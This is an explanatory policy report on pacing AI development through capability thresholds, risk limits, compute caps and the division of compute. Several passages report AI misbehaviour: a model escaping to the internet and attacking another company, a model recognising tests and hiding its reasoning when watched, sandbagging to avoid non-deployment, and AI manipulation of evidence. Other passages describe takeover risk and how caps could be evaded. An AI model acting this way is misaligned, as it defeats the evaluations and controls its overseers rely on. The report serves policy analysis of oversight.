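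Power moves among the four actors in five forms, called economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power. A lending system that turns down a business has economic power over it. A search assistant has epistemic power when it determines which facts people come across, and a system that writes much of what people read has narrative power over how they interpret those facts. Software that decides a claim for a state benefit has authoritative power, and a driverless lorry has physical power. The same act often involves several forms of power. For example, refusing a benefit also costs the claimant money.

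Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues call their arguments largely conceptual, and their framework does not quantify any of the five forms. It is meant to help identify where AI has upset an existing balance, for instance when officials formally make decisions that software has in effect already made. It also assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy, so it would need reworking before anyone used it to compare China with the United States.

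Turning either scheme into a single score would be a mistake, because the result would depend on how the forms of power are weighted. Suppose a panel rates a popular chatbot and a benefits system from 0 to 10 on the five forms of power. The chatbot gets 3 for economic power, 9 for epistemic, 7 for narrative, 1 for authoritative and 0 for physical, an average of 4.0. The benefits system gets 6, 2, 1, 9 and 0, an average of 3.6. If the panel counts authoritative power double, the chatbot falls to 3.5 and the benefits system rises to 4.5, although neither system has changed. The political scientist David Baldwin has long warned against treating power as one-dimensional or equating it with resources such as money. Even for capability, which is easier to test, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, prefer a profile of a model's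 strengths and weaknesses.

A crude ranking can change a debate. Defenders of composite measures can point to the Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income and persuaded governments to look beyond economic growth. But a limit on influence would need a measure precise enough to determine who must obey it.

The objection that influence depends on context is weaker against a measure confined to one context. Competition authorities measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, which squares each firm's percentage share and adds the results. Three firms with 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a market score 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. The score is meaningful because officials must first define the market. A government could apply the same calculation to the share of a country's loan applications or job screenings that pass through each AI model. It would then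 know how far one model's errors could spread in that line of business. To learn how much influence the model has over each decision, the government would also have to sample cases and check how often the lender or employer overruled the model.

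## Choosing a threshold

Turning a measurement into a rule requires choosing a threshold and a consequence. For example, a government that knew what share of its country's loan applications passed through one AI model would still have to decide how large a share was too large and what to do about it. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) calls such rules if-then commitments. If a model has a certain capability, its developer must delay it until certain protections are in place. His example is the ability to guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. He calls the capability that triggers the duty a tripwire, whereas Bostrom used the word for an automatic detector around an AI. Most of the tripwires Karnofsky found came from AI companies, which gave little explanation of how they had chosen them.

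### Inputs, capability and risk

Governments and companies can set a threshold on what goes into a model, on what the model can do, or on the chance that it will lead to disaster.

An input threshold takes the least knowledge to apply. For the legal limits on training compute, an official needs only an estimate of the training run's FLOP, which the developer can supply before training starts.

Checking a capability threshold requires a model that is at least partly trained, tests hard enough to reach the limit, and some assurance that the tests brought out everything the model can do. Karnofsky suggests pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that evaluators could run. In the weapons example, the model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. That is slow and expensive, so evaluators would mostly use cheaper tests,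 chosen so that a model that fails them would almost certainly fail the limit eval too. A model that passes a cheaper test is not necessarily dangerous, but the limit eval is then worth running.

To apply a risk threshold, assessors also have to know who will have access to the model, how well its safeguards resist attack and what the model might do if its goals went wrong. They then have to use all of this to estimate the probability of harm.

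Toh and Jain propose rating a system on its capability, autonomy, field of use, and purpose and safety record, then putting it in the strictest tier that any one rating indicates. A model with modest capabilities that could acquire resources and start other agents would therefore face strict rules. Using the strictest tier avoids the arbitrary weights in Watson's score, but one mistaken rating can put a system in the wrong tier.

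### Automated research in three company frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a voluntary framework of capability thresholds. Each company evaluates its own models and can change its own thresholds. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, these frameworks nevertheless became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

The table compares the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. All three cover automated AI research, but Anthropic sets no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

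| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research | High: the model helps as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: fully automated AI research, or a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for months | Acceleration: AI has substantially sped up progress against historical rates. Automation: AI can replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at similar cost |
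| Evidence | What the company observes or expects, compared with its fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much | Automated tests, then closer study and a judgement by an internal advisory group | Early-warning tests, with an alert level set below the threshold |
| What follows | Security research, AI review of logs from critical development work, alignment tests, and a risk report with outside review | High: stronger security. Critical: no further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Tighter security for the weights, and a review of the safety case for release or large-scale internal use |
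| If rivals take fewer precautions | It commits to delay only in certain competitive situations | It may relax its requirements | Its own adoption may depend on theirs |

Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, is harder to reach than it sounds. Suppose a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient, a combined gain of 9×. Two normal years would then bring 81×, so the pace has doubled only if a single year brings about 81×. Making researchers twice as productive might not be enough, because doubling research inputs need not double progress.

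The same facts would count differently at each company. The Indian Express reported that METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic, with an interval that extends above and below the company's threshold of 2. The estimate is far below the fivefold speed that OpenAI links to its Critical threshold. Google DeepMind does not define "substantially" with a number, so 1.9 could reasonably qualify.

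*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes what Anthropic did when it reached the threshold. On 9 November 2026, the company published an assessment in which it said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The next day, in an amended prospectus, it told investors that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Both statements can be true, since the policy covers expected as well as observed acceleration. Including expected acceleration makes sense because benchmark scores rise only after the research behind them is finished, so a company that waited for the scores would always act late.

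But outsiders cannot check a forecast they haven't seen. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing the company's forecasts for future models, and the prospectus leaves out which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects and when.

Even the observed evidence left room for argument. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the line by 15 July. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the line had not been crossed by then, and that the company's private figures implied a factor of 1.97 by METR's calculation. The evidence was too imprecise to distinguish that from 2. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, read its later assessment and thought the company was already over the line (*AI is dramatically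 accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

METR also agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. A company can therefore cross a capability threshold while the risk is still low, which lets the threshold serve as an early warning. The threshold is useful only if crossing it leads to changes. Anthropic's plans at this point are mostly research, monitoring and reporting, and it told investors it was still evaluating the implications.

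### Exceptions for careless rivals

According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. The February 2026 version dropped that unconditional promise. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research.

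Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model has strong protections, which Anthropic must then match. If a careless rival is close behind, Anthropic does not promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" doing so. If comparison with rivals is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the decision.

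OpenAI has a looser exception. Fortune (2025) reported that the company might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic's argument is reasonable for one company deciding alone, but a threshold is most needed in a close race with a careless rival. If every company keeps the same exception, each can cite the others as its reason not to stop.

### How sure a company has to be

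In July 2026, one of OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw in the company's own code, reached the open internet and attacked another company. OpenAI's framework rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if the escape did not cross that line, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought the model might have to demonstrate a more severe break-in, such as gaining deep control of a computer's operating system. Both readings are defensible, because one real attack is clear evidence of ability but involves only a few systems.

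In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold. In a notice on critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI also used a cautious test for crossing the threshold, concluding from test results and expert opinion that it could not rule those capabilities out. The choice of test can matter more than the threshold's number or wording, because waiting for proof that a model is dangerous puts the burden of proof on the evaluators, whereas "cannot rule out" puts it on the company that wants to go ahead.

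### The classified test in the United States

The US government chose to keep its benchmarking classified. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, told a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals-intelligence agency, to design a framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. The NSA's director determines which models the framework covers. Participation is formally voluntary, because an executive order cannot create new duties without a law behind it. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the White House intends to keep the framework secret too.

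De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, but she objects that a developer cannot tell whether its model is covered, what happens when the 30 days run out, or how to appeal. She points out that American export rules published the encryption key lengths, in bits, at which controls applied, while the government's assessment methods stayed secret. A company could compare its product with the published number and know its obligations.

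She wants an equivalent for AI, with a public list of the capabilities that trigger review, such as automated hacking, and a compute or capability screen that officials update as the technology changes. The hardest tests could stay classified. If the review period ended without a decision, the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power to stop it.

The comparison works better for duties than for measurement. A key length is an exact number that the product's designers chose, while a developer has to run tests to learn how well its model can hack. The term "automated hacking" also does not specify how much capability is too much. A compute threshold would avoid these problems, but the capability it corresponds to changes as algorithms improve. Keeping test questions secret stops companies from training on them, but it does not justify hiding the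 categories of capability, the length of a review or its outcome.

### A limit of 24 hours and a measurement of 14.5

Suppose a government requires strict safeguards for any model with a 50 per cent time horizon above 24 hours of human working time. Testers measure a new model at 14.5 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 6 to 98 hours. Whether the safeguards apply depends on how the government wrote the rule.

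| Condition for avoiding the safeguards | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The best estimate is below 24 hours | 14.5 is below 24 | No safeguards |
| The best estimate is below 12 hours, a twofold safety margin | 14.5 is above 12 | Safeguards apply |
| The whole interval is below 24 hours | 98 is above 24 | Safeguards apply |

The chance that the model is really over the 24-hour limit is substantial. A rough estimate is about 30 per cent, if 14.5 hours is the median and the upper half of the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with 2.5 per cent of the probability above 98 hours. A symmetrical curve fitted to the interval alone on the same scale would be centred on 24.2 hours, the geometric mean of 6 and 98, and would give about 50 per cent.

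Requiring the whole interval to fall below the limit is the safest rule, but it lowers the limit in practice. The top of this interval is 6.8 times the best estimate. If every model had the same relative uncertainty, a 24-hour limit would exempt only models measured below about 3.5 hours (24 ÷ 6.8). GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 3 hours 34 minutes on METR's enlarged set of tasks, so a government that set a 24-hour limit would be applying strict safeguards to models more than a year old.

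A margin also gives a developer time to build safeguards. At METR's estimated doubling time of 131 days, a developer whose best model has a time horizon of 14.5 hours would reach 24 hours in about 95 days. If safeguards take six months to build, a warning at 14.5 hours comes too late. Anthropic's early policy called for a sixfold buffer in its evaluations. In October 2024 the company replaced it with informal estimates of how quickly capability would grow, because it judged the science of evaluation too immature to say how large the buffer should be. That is a fair reason to distrust the figure of six, but it is also a reason to set a generous margin rather than have no number.

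The right margin depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If the government applies safeguards to a model that is below the limit, the developer loses some revenue, customers wait for a useful product, and rivals may catch up. Frequent false alarms would also make companies and officials less willing to act on a real one. If the government lets through a model that is above the limit, the model may help someone carry out a serious attack before anyone notices. For a model with a 30 per cent chance of being above the limit, safeguards are worth imposing if wrongly letting it through would do more than 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, times as much harm as applying them unnecessarily.

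That ratio depends on how a developer releases a model. A company that hosts its model can withdraw it when new evidence appears, which limits the damage from an optimistic test. Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, so a much wider margin makes sense. Testers could also narrow the interval by adding more long tasks, which would be a much smaller burden than either mistake.

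### Models that recognise tests

A margin based on a statistical interval does not account for other sources of error. Testers may have used poor tools or prompts, as when the same model's scores fell after METR tested it with new software. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and act differently.

According to 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, evaluators found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When they told it that someone was reading its chain of thought, it wrote down much less of its reasoning. OpenAI had paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests. The evaluators told the company that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

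The Astra findings weaken the evidence about how the model behaves, but they do not show that it hid its abilities. Its hacking skill was plain enough to make OpenAI stop. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 4 per cent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half its tests at random, evaluators will see it break the rule in 2 per cent of them, and they could correct for an error of that size. But recognition is unlikely to be random, because an elaborate scene meant to tempt a model into serious harm probably looks more artificial than a routine request. If the model recognised 95 per cent of those scenes, evaluators would see it break the rule in only 0.2 per cent of them, a twentieth of the true rate.

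A capability score is too low if the model does badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. 80,000 Hours notes that researchers have caught models doing this after the models worked out that a high score would keep them from being deployed. Sandbagging is worse for a capability threshold than ordinary error because the models most likely to be over the limit are also the best able to hide it.

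Evaluators have two main ways to look for sandbagging. One is to read the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose and exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist about how it had trained and tested the model made METR more confident in that conclusion. Reviewing reasoning depends on the model writing down what it is thinking, and Astra wrote less when it believed someone was reading.

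The other method is retraining, which the AI Futures Project recommends. Evaluators train the model briefly on tasks like those in the test. If its score rises much more than a little practice could explain, the ability was probably there already. This method doesn't depend on the model's reasoning being honest, but it does require access to the training process, which outside testers rarely have. By the time a model reaches the threshold for automated research, AI systems may be doing much of the analysis on which the verdict depends. Anthropic recommends that developers at that threshold allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

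### One per cent a month

If capability doesn't reliably indicate danger, a government could limit the danger directly. The AI Futures Project suggests, as an example, that companies "must incur less than 1% existential risk per month". Existential risk here means the chance that AI permanently takes power from humanity, possibly killing everyone.

The number comes from the group's illustrative forecast of the most dangerous period, between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, that period lasts 1.5 years and carries a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. With risk limits, the group supposes that the United States could cut the chance to about 40 per cent while staying ahead of China. Three companies operating for 18 months make 54 company-months, and the monthly risk r that adds up to 40 per cent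 satisfies

(1 − r)⁵⁴ = 0.6

which gives r = 0.94 per cent, or roughly 1 per cent. The same calculation for a 75 per cent chance of takeover gives about 2.5 per cent a month, so the limit would cut each company's monthly risk by a little more than half.

The result depends on the length of the period as well as the risk. Slowing down would presumably stretch the 18 months. If it added a year, there would be 90 company-months, and the monthly limit would have to fall to 0.57 per cent to keep the total risk at 40 per cent. The group also expects less risk in the early months than in the later ones, so it would set the maximum for any one month above the average.

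The group calls its limit "enormously high". By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure in each hour of flight. The 1 per cent figure is an estimate of what one country could achieve while competing with another, and the group does not present it as an acceptable risk. If China adopted similar limits, the United States could lower the figure.

Despite these numbers, the group argues for a risk limit because it would reward the right decisions. A fixed cap on research compute slows every company by the same rule, however careful, and adds most of the extra time at lower levels of capability, where the danger is smaller. Under a risk limit, a company could go faster by proving that its methods were safe. It could also lower its risk score by withdrawing a model caught sabotaging research, or by choosing a less efficient design whose reasoning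 people could read.

This assumes that somebody can estimate the risk. The group proposes several independent assessors with the same access as an employee. The government would then take a weighted average of their estimates. Suppose three assessors, weighted equally, put a company's monthly risk at 0.2, 0.5 and 5 per cent. The average is 1.9 per cent, so the company would have to slow down, although two of the three think it is well within the limit. If the government used the middle estimate instead, the company could carry on.

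Experience could not show which assessor was right. It would take about 300 company-months without a takeover to show with 95 per cent confidence that the monthly risk was below 1 per cent. With three companies, that is more than eight years, for a period expected to last 18 months. Aviation regulators can learn from component tests and past failures, but a single AI takeover could leave no chance to learn from it. The assessors would also be forecasting systems that did not yet exist, while the field was changing faster than ever before. The group notes that METR's existing review of risks at several AI companies contains no numerical estimates of risk.

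The assessors would also have to agree on what they were estimating, because a takeover could happen in many small steps. The group mentions a chief executive who can no longer switch off the company's own data centre as an early marker, and more than a billion deaths as a late one. A government might have lost the power to respond by the time the late marker was reached, but an early marker is vaguer and harder to get everyone to accept. Companies would press for lower estimates, and a hostile government could use high ones to punish a firm it disliked, which would have no clear way to prove bias. The group therefore ranks a risk limit as the best regime in principle but the hardest to run.

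## Capping and dividing compute

Auditors can count chips far more easily than they can estimate the risk of an AI takeover, so most concrete plans for pacing AI regulate compute. A government could cap compute by forbidding any training run above a set size. It could also divide compute by limiting how much a developer may use to build stronger models.

### A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) explains how the worldwide 10²⁴ FLOP cap in the MAGIC proposal would work. Miotti wrote the plan for Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The cap was roughly the compute he thought ChatGPT had needed, and only one international laboratory could train a model above it. Between a lower "danger threshold" and the cap, a developer would have to persuade a regulator that its run was safe. Projects below the danger threshold would need no permission.

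One large country would go first, passing its own cap and registering every large project. It would also set up a "kill switch", Miotti's term for a team of officials who could order a developer or cloud company to halt a run or withdraw a model. They would practise every few months, for instance by taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Miotti hoped that most AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of the summit, but none has adopted such a cap.

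Each of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list took at least ten times as much compute as the cap would allow. Llama 3.1 405B took about 38 times as much, and Grok 4 about 500 times. The cap would also have stopped some downloadable models that took less compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. A thousand H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would reach the cap in 29 days. At 2025 prices those chips cost about $31 million, so the cap would restrict many organisations besides the largest AI companies.

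Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty around the same 10²⁴ FLOP cap. They set it low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and because they expected better algorithms to make a 10²⁴ model more capable by the time a treaty took effect. People could keep using existing models, but developers would need approval for any new training run above 10²² FLOP. The treaty would also ban post-training with more than 10²³ FLOP, since developers could otherwise keep improving old models. Meta's supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3 405B, which used about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, would have broken that rule.

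Later plans allow much more compute. By April 2025 Miotti had co-written one that bans only runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and requires a licence from 10²⁵, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. It also limits each data centre to 10¹⁹ operations a second, the peak speed of about 10,000 H100s. A centre at that limit would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so other countries would have plenty of time to react if anyone openly broke the cap.

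### Finding the chips

A cap needs rules, ways to prevent violations, and checks to catch those that still happen. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares these to income tax, where a code defines what people owe, employers withhold it from wages, and auditors look for cheating.

The first practical step is a register of who holds the chips. New chips would be relatively easy to track, because one company makes the most advanced lithography machines and three make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Chips already in use are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* cites Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to a company. Further work could identify many of the others, but perhaps a million would remain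 unaccounted for.

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would ban keeping more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. Governments would look for larger undeclared clusters through sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

Developers would then report planned runs and submit their code. Inspectors would at first have continuous access to the chips, supported by cameras and by meters on the power supply and network. They could also repeat part of a training run to check whether it gave the result the developer declared. If doubts remained, they could switch the chips off. Penalties would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting a project by other means.

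The size of a hidden cluster mostly determines whether a search would find it. The table combines the detection estimates in *How to Catch a GPU* with the time each cluster would need at 40 per cent of peak speed.

| H100-equivalent chips | What an observer would see | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 9.5 months | About 790 years |
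| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 29 days | About 79 years |
| 10,000 | Large cooling equipment on a small building, which satellites can usually spot | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | A site that is difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 9.5 months |

Searching for suspicious buildings can't enforce a cap as low as 10²⁴ operations, because a cluster in a shipping container could break it within a year. Enforcing a cap that low depends on tracking nearly every chip. Breaking a cap of 10²⁷ within a year would take about 80,000 chips, which are much harder to hide, though the paper does not rule out a concealed site of that size. But 10²⁷ is about twice the compute of the largest run Epoch AI knows of, so the cap that is easier to enforce would not have stopped any known model.

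### Slowing the links between chips

Chips could also enforce a cap themselves. Sastry and colleagues list physical limits on chip-to-chip networking as one method, and five of the eight plans in *How to Catch a GPU* include limits on the speed or delay of these connections. Chips inside an approved group would exchange data at full speed, but their connections to anything outside the group would be slow.

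Slow links between groups of chips hinder training much more than answering questions, because training needs far more communication. In ordinary training, each group of chips works on its own share of the data, and the groups then combine their adjustments to the weights before the next round. For a model with 400 billion parameters, at two bytes each, a group has to send 800 gigabytes each round. Over a link of one gigabit a second, that takes 6,400 seconds, or nearly two hours, so a run with a million rounds would spend about 200 years sending data. A long answer to a customer is only a few kilobytes, so the slow link would hardly affect it.

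However, developers can change how they train. If the groups work alone for 500 rounds at a time and compress their adjustments tenfold before sending them, they make 2,000 exchanges of 640 seconds each, which take 15 days in total. The model would probably be somewhat worse, but the limit would no longer prevent the run. A regulator could slow the link further, but at some point this would make the chips less useful for legitimate work with images and video.

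Low-bandwidth training of this kind also weakens limits on the size of a site. A thousand sites with 16 H100s each would together hold about as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. They would cost around $500 million, and somebody would have to buy the chips without appearing in the register, so tracking chip sales is a better defence than inspecting buildings.

### Chip controls in 2026

Most of this technology is not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that three tools were not good enough for governance in April 2026: chips that reliably meter their own computation, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and enforcement built into hardware. Al Ramiah and colleagues also want chips that stop working until an authority renews their licence, but acknowledge that some of the hardware changes in their plan are not ready.

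Checking a chip's location is closer to practical use. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a trusted server signals a chip, which replies with a hard-to-forge identity. Signals travel about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. The method has worked in demonstrations with H100s, but it does not show what a chip is computing.

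The Chip Security Act would make the US Commerce Department require such checks and would oblige chipmakers to report credible signs of diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on 3 December 2026 the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The act's supporters mainly want to stop smuggling. Erich Grunewald, a compute researcher, told Transformer that shell companies import chips legally into countries such as Malaysia, relabel them and send them on to China, sometimes 10,000 at a time.

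Companies can rent chips instead of smuggling them, and the United States moved to restrict this in November. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said its new rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant compute to companies based in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed that accounts for arithmetic precision. That is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

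At 40 per cent of peak speed, 750 H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 39 days and 10²⁵ in about 13 months. The rule makes it hard for a Chinese company to train a frontier model on rented American chips, but still allows it to train modest ones. It covers data centres that share work over a network, so splitting a large job between linked sites does not avoid it. A company that rented 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators might stay under the threshold, as long as it did not combine them for one run.

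The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that an operator needs a licence to start using installed chips for a restricted customer. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November to get one. Suppliers have to ask who owns a data centre's customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers remote training of a model for a restricted company. A shell company that hides its owner could evade the ownership checks, much as it evades checks on shipments.

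The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS previously advised that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power, and supported a bill to give it authority over that service. The rule also has a different purpose from a cap, because it limits what rivals can rent but leaves American developers free to train models of any size.

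### Dividing a company's compute

The AI Futures Project would limit what developers do with their chips rather than the size of any one training run. Its plan would reserve 70 per cent of compute for outside customers and have companies use at least 25 per cent for safety research that they publish. About 5 per cent would remain for making models more capable, including training, experiments and the AI agents that do research.

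The group thinks this would cost companies less than a ban, because they could keep earning money from existing models. The same rule can also produce a pause. If the required share were 100 per cent, a company could use its compute only to run finished models for customers. It would have none left for training or experiments, and any chips its customers did not need would stand idle. The pause would be incomplete, because the company could still prepare training data in advance and its engineers could keep making models cheaper to run.

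A rule that reserves a share of compute for safety research has to define safety research. Work on making a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful, and the company knows far more than a regulator about which effect is larger. The group therefore proposes that work should count as safety research only if the company publishes it. A company that used its safety share to make stronger models would then pay the full cost of the work and share the benefit with all its competitors. Auditors would mostly check that the company had published the code and results, and would not have to judge the purpose of each experiment.

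A company that had to publish everything might keep its best code out of its safety experiments, which would make the research less relevant to the models that need it most. The group would start with a safety share of about 5 per cent and let companies withhold some code, such as anything that revealed a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors to let them withhold more, but the auditors would require them to publish any advance in capabilities. If the system worked, the government would raise the share to 25 per cent.

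To estimate the slowdown, the group assumes the published safety work helps capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of compute would, so companies in its model advance as if they spent a tenth of their compute on capability research. The group thinks the United States could gain at most about a year by acting alone, since China would take about a year to catch up if American developers stopped entirely.

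If a rule limits only the share of a company's compute that goes to research, the amount can still grow with the total. Suppose the rule cuts a company's research compute to a tenth of its previous level, and the company's stock of chips then triples every year. In a little over two years, its research would use as much compute as it did before the rule. To prevent this, the government would have to keep lowering the research share or limit the total as well.

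### Evading the shares

A developer would be most tempted to hide research in the 70 per cent of compute set aside for customers. A friendly outside firm could pay to run the developer's model on thousands of programming problems, keep the best attempts and sell them back as training data. Reinforcement learning uses much of its compute to generate attempts, so the developer would have moved a compute-intensive part of its research into the customer share. If one-twentieth of the customer compute went on this, it would add 3.5 per cent of the company's total compute to the effective capability budget, raising it from 5 to 8.5 per cent.

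The AI Futures Project proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data, and not to train on customers' data or any other data they retain from serving customers. Auditors would check compliance, and whistleblowers could report violations. These checks should catch a large, regular trade in data. Small purchases through several intermediaries would be harder to spot, and a ban on all AI-generated data might be hard to apply because much ordinary text and code now comes from AI.

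A developer could also leave chips out of the total. If it has 100,000 chips, the 5 per cent share for capability work is 5,000. If it rented another 5,000 through a subsidiary or partner without declaring them, it would double its compute for capability work while adding only 5 per cent to its fleet. Auditors would therefore need to see its contracts and payments as well as its usage records.

### Research that needs little compute

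Neither capping nor dividing compute directly limits the discovery of better algorithms. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues assume, the largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink to a third of its size each year to give the same protection. A limit of 16 chips would fall to five after one year and to fewer than two after two years. After three years, a single H100 would exceed it.

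How much a compute limit would also slow this progress depends on how much compute the research needs. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, is evidence that some major ideas need little. Sastry and colleagues note that its inventors used about as much data and compute as researchers already had. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. But Pachocki of OpenAI thinks that pretraining research depends more on experiments than on mathematics, and large experiments take a lot of compute.

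How the pace of research depends on compute matters a great deal for the AI Futures Project's plan. Suppose a company cuts its research compute to a sixth. If pace is proportional to compute, research becomes six times slower. If pace follows the square root of compute, research becomes only about 2.4 times slower, and a sudden idea like the transformer could cancel much of the delay.

AI agents should make research more dependent on compute, because the agents run on chips. When people did all the work, a limit on compute restricted their experiments but not their thinking time. At a company whose agents do much of the research, a limit would restrict both the experiments and the number of agents it could run. This makes compute limits more effective late in the automation of research than the history of the transformer suggests.

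Scher and colleagues' treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, and inspectors would check that permitted training used only approved methods. They think the ban would be practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how researchers could evade the ban by developing new methods on a small secret cluster and then using them for training on a large monitored one. Inspectors who reviewed the training code might notice an unfamiliar method. They could also scan what people ask AI models to do, but running a model takes few chips, so this would give high confidence only if nearly every cluster were monitored.

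### The case against caps

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up useful AI, hurt companies and financial markets, and end the American lead. They also acknowledge that inspectors might leak commercial or military secrets, and that a government could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. They accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative carries a substantial chance of human extinction. Someone who thinks that chance is tiny has little reason to accept them. A cap of 10²⁴ would also block many models that nobody considers dangerous.

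Fist, Khan and colleagues raise a milder objection in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They accept that governments should prepare, but are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, especially if governments regulate badly. They want any measure to target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and avoid putting careful companies or countries at a disadvantage. It should also have few downsides if automated research turns out not to be dangerous, and should not create an authority that is likely to misuse its power. A fixed cap fails the first test because it also applies to harmless large models. Fist, Khan and colleagues would prefer developers to move resources away from the riskiest research once it crosses a threshold, which is closer to dividing compute than to capping it.

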